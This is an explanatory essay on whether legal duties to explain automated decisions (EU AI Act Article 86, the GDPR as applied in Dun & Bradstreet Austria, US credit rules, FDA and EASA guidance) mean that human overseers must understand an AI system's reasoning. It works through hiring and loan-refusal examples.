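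Restricting what the agent can do would protect applicants more reliably than expecting her to notice everything. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing an agent's permissions outside the language model, and they regard an inventory of its external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the provider's basic task. If the email system refuses to send a rejection without her approval, the model cannot get one sent, whatever its reasoning. The provider can know these limits even when the agent's work is too open-ended for anyone to list every possible mistake, because it can still list everything the agent is able to access or affect. That list stays accurate only while the agent stays the same, and Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

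Permissions and logs do not explain why an applicant came 43rd. But if the log has preserved the inputs, the employer can rerun the ranking with one thing changed, as in the hint experiments. Suppose the agent had found a web page about the applicant. The employer runs the ranking ten times with the page and ten without it, since a language model's output can vary from run to run. If she makes the shortlist in two of the first ten runs and eight of the second, the page very probably counted against her, because a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The recruiter could then read the page and decide whether it should have counted, without relying on the chain of thought. The recruiter couldn't do this for 200 applicants, but a safety team could do it for a monthly sample and for anyone who complained.

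## Whether duties to give reasons reach the overseer

An applicant who complains about her ranking may have a legal right to an explanation, even if the recruiter who turned her down never saw one. Several laws require organisations to give reasons, which suggests a further argument that overseers should understand a system's reasoning. If a bank has to tell people why it rejected them, it has to know why, and the person overseeing the system seems the obvious person to know. *Unlocking the Black Box* (Pavlidis, 2024) makes the broader claim that explainability is a "prerequisite for accountability, fairness, public trust, and effective regulation and supervision".

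The argument depends on whom these laws require organisations to inform.

| Rule | Who gives the reasons | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The person affected by a decision |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for an automated decision | The person whose data it used |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The applicant |
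| US exemption for clinical decision software | The developer, if it wants the exemption | The clinician |
| EU aviation guidance on machine learning | The developer | The pilot or air traffic controller |

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person require a deployer to explain the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision about her, and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

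The right in Article 86 covers most of the uses the Act lists in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Medical devices are high-risk under a different annex, so a patient cannot use it to find out why the X-ray tool cleared her film. If overseers needed a system's reasons only to pass them on under Article 86, the radiologist would not need them.

*Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024) traces the right to Parliament, which proposed it during the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 draft did not contain it, but the final Act does. Parliament also proposed wording for Article 13 about understanding how a system functions, which negotiators dropped. Lawmakers therefore considered reasons for both groups, but adopted an explicit duty to explain only towards affected people.

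It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable, and this year's amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems without changing Article 86. But the amendment's official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, also has a transitional rule for high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed duties apply. The Act covers the organisations that supply and use such a system only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every system in use today is in that position, so Article 86 probably has no practical effect before December 2027. A private bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged could avoid it for longer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

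### A phone contract for €10 a month

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The leading case on the meaning of this phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed indicated very good credit standing, even though she had been refused. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to tell her more, and the company objected that this would reveal a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the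 company had broken the law, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. The customer challenged this in a second court, which asked the Court of Justice what information the company had to give her.

The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it.

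An expert appointed by the Austrian court had thought the company should disclose its formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a small further change could make invalid. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that put trade secrets first.

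The word "actually" rules out an explanation that sounds sensible but does not match the calculation. If the Austrian court confirmed that the result the company had disclosed differed from the one that led to the refusal, the Court also required the company to explain the difference. European data protection law therefore requires something close to faithfulness, which many post hoc methods cannot guarantee.

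The judgment reveals less about overseers than it might seem to, because the duty fell on the credit-rating company, while the phone operator's staff may have known only that the customer had a bad rating. The duty fell on the rating company because of a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Nannini describes it, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

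The Court was also interpreting a right that concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer examines each case and has a real say in the outcome, the decision may not count as solely automated. The GDPR's duty to explain is therefore clearest where no one effectively oversees the decision, which makes it a poor guide to what an effective overseer must understand.

After an automated decision, the GDPR generally allows people to demand human intervention and contest the decision. The Court said that the explanation is mainly meant to help people use these rights. Whoever handles the challenge has to be able to check the stated reasons, because otherwise they would know less about the case than the customer does.

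### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give applicants specific reasons, and under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot just say that an applicant failed to reach the required score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that a lender cannot avoid this duty by saying its algorithm is too complex to explain. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on the Bureau's guidance.

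The reasons can be very brief. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying how or why this counted against the applicant. The commentary also allows a lender that uses a points-based score to choose the main reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and reporting the factors on which she fell furthest behind.

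| | Income | Savings | Debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 40 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Average of people who only just passed | 45 | 25 | 35 | 105 |
| Average of all applicants | 48 | 14 | 50 | 112 |

The applicant is furthest behind on savings, by 15 points, when compared with people who only just passed, but furthest behind on debts, by 20 points, when compared with all applicants. The lender could correctly name either as the main reason. SHAP values depend on the comparison group in the same way. A loan officer who saw only the notice could not tell how the model treats savings or debts in general.

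The timing rules also allow the notice to come after the decision. A lender generally has 30 days after a completed application to notify the applicant. It can leave the reasons out of that notice, tell the applicant that she may ask for them, and supply them within 30 days of her request. Software can select the reasons, and these rules don't require the loan officer to see them before deciding.

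### Rules written for the professional

Two sets of rules do concern what the person using the system can understand. US law exempts some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, a health professional must be able to independently review the basis of the software's recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on the software. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so it cannot cover the X-ray tool. It might cover a program that suggests a drug from a patient's notes and published treatment guidelines.

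The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained this condition in 2022 guidance, which it revised in January 2026. In the 2022 version, the FDA interpreted "basis" broadly and recommended describing the algorithm's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of clinical testing. It also recommended that the software point out relevant information that is missing or unusual for each patient. A clinician with all of this would know something about both the program's reasoning and its limits.

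Software that fails the condition is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a medical device and require evidence that it is safe and effective. The exemption therefore treats a clinician's ability to check the reasoning as a substitute for the regulator's scrutiny. This partly supports the view that overseers need reasons, but US law also permits clinical software whose reasoning nobody can review, provided it meets the requirements for devices.

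The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more direct. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from "operational explainability", which is for the people who use a system in flight or in air traffic control. Developers should give these users understandable information about how the system produces its results, with suitable detail and at the right time. Operational explainability also covers the system's limits. EASA wants the system to indicate how reliable its output is, and wants monitoring of whether the system is still within the conditions it was designed for.

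If a system advised a pilot to divert because the runway ahead was flooded, she could confirm the flooding by radio. If it also warned her that it had never been tested in such heavy rain, she would know to confirm it before acting. She needs both the reason and the warning before she has to decide.

EASA's paper is guidance, though the agency began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. This year's amendment to the AI Act also changed the EU's main aviation law. Certain future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, according to the text on EUR-Lex. Those requirements include Articles 13 and 14, so the meaning of "interpret" will be a question in aviation too.

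### From the applicant's right to the overseer's duty

The argument from affected people's rights can now be set out in steps:

1. A bank that refuses someone a loan owes her a true account of the main reasons.
2. The bank cannot give an account that it does not have.
3. The loan officer who oversees the system makes the decision on the bank's behalf.
4. So the loan officer must understand the system's reasons.

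The first two steps are sound wherever one of these duties applies. The third is true of many banks, though not of those that let the system decide alone. But the conclusion does not follow, because a bank can know things its loan officer does not. A colleague in another department can write the explanation weeks later, using stored records and tests the officer never sees. In the Austrian case, another company had to supply the explanation.

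Defenders of the argument can reply that such an explanation might misdescribe the decision. If the officer rejected the applicant only because the score was low, a letter about savings and debts would give grounds she never considered. The objection is serious when the officer exercised judgement, because the letter then has to include her own reasons, which only she can supply. When she merely approved the system's recommendation, the letter accurately describes how the bank reached its decision, but it also shows that she contributed nothing.

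Under the commentary on Regulation B, if a credit applicant fails on the score alone, the lender takes its reasons from the scoring system. If the score falls in a middle band and an employee then assesses and rejects the applicant, the reasons must come from both the score and the employee's assessment. A duty to explain therefore reaches the overseer, but it requires her to record why she decided as she did. She needs the system's reasons for that record only if she took them into account.

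Showing the officer the reasons would take the bank little extra work, since it has to produce them anyway, but seeing them might not improve her decisions. In most of the experiments with human overseers, explanations made people agree with the system more often without helping them catch its mistakes. We therefore cannot conclude from the applicant's right to an explanation that the officer would do better with one.

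### Different explanations for different readers

Even if the officer receives an explanation, one meant for the applicant may not suit her. Nannini distinguishes three settings. Developers and deployers use explanations internally to debug and monitor a system, regulators use them to check compliance, and affected people use them to understand and contest a decision. He expects a different trade-off between detail, accuracy and secrecy in each. A loan officer with one application in front of her fits none of these settings, since she is neither debugging the system nor contesting its decision.

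Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, examine the difference more systematically. They ask what purpose each legal duty to explain serves, and work out which properties an explanation needs for that purpose. Their results for the two relevant parts of the Act look like this:

| Property of the explanation | For affected people (Article 86) | For deployers and overseers (Articles 13 and 14) |
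|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One decision | Single outputs and the system as a whole |
| When people need it | After the decision | Before and after |
| Includes only factors that mattered | Required | Preferable |
| Covers the model's full rationale | Not required | Required within reason |
| Short | Required | Not required |
| Resists manipulation | Partly required | Required |

This is their interpretation, and it supports the view that overseers need reasons more strongly than the text does, since Articles 13 and 14 never expressly require an explanation of each output. Even on this reading, overseers and applicants need different information. A short letter about one refusal would leave out most of what the officer needs, while the officer's information would be far too long for the applicant.

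The paper also scores ten explanation methods for each duty. SHAP ranks first for both, with 0.80 out of 1 for Article 86 and 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14. The first figure is the average of 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity. Sovrano and colleagues produced the underlying ratings by revising a ChatGPT draft based on published research, and they do not present the scores as proof of compliance. The perfect score for faithfulness is hard to accept because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same SHAP value is compatible with opposite model behaviour. A bank that chose SHAP because of this ranking could still give its customers and staff misleading explanations.

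### One refused loan

The applicant with 80 points can show where the two duties meet. Suppose she applied to a European bank after Article 86 had taken effect, and a loan officer reviewed her score and confirmed the refusal. When she asks for an explanation, the bank replies that a model scored her application, an officer reviewed the result, and the main element of the decision was an outstanding car loan of €8,000. Without that loan, she would have had 55 points for debts instead of 30, and her total of 105 would have been enough.

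The applicant finished paying off her car last month, but the credit register does not show this yet. She sends the bank a receipt. The officer checks the reason the applicant was given against the receipt and reverses the decision. Here the two duties coincide because both the applicant and the officer need to know why the system reached this result, though the officer needs to know only once the applicant has objected.

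The reason was much more useful to the applicant than it would have been to the officer on the day of the refusal. Both could have read that a car loan had lowered the score, but only the applicant knew she had repaid it. The person affected often knows facts like this that the overseer doesn't.

The provider could help the bank with its reply. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* suggests that an explanation card supplied to the deployer under Article 13 could be an input for the explanation the deployer owes under Article 86. The bank's software could turn such a card into a letter automatically, so the bank could send the information without the officer seeing it.

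The duties differ when we consider all the bank's refusals. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people a month, and 60 of them have recently repaid a loan. An audit finds that the bank wrongly refused 15 of these 60 because the register was out of date, and 20 of the other 940 for various reasons.

If one refused applicant in ten asks for an explanation, only one or two of the 15 will discover the mistake. An officer who knows about the delay in the register can look for a recent final payment in each applicant's bank statements and ask for a receipt. She could find all 15 errors by checking those 60 files, or one error for every four files, compared with one for every 47 among the other refusals. She needs this information before she reviews any application, and no applicant would receive it in a letter about their own case.

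The explanations given to applicants can still help the bank discover this limit of the system. If three people in one month send receipts for loans that the register still lists, someone who reads all the complaints may notice the pattern and order the audit. To benefit from this, the bank has to record why each challenge succeeded and pass the result on to the officers, which is a task for the systemic layer of oversight.

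Complaints will not expose the opposite error. If the register is also slow to record new loans, the system will approve some people who have just borrowed heavily elsewhere and cannot afford another loan. They are unlikely to ask for an explanation, since they got what they wanted, so the officer has to catch these cases herself. The bank should tell her about the delay and have her also check approved applicants for recent borrowing.
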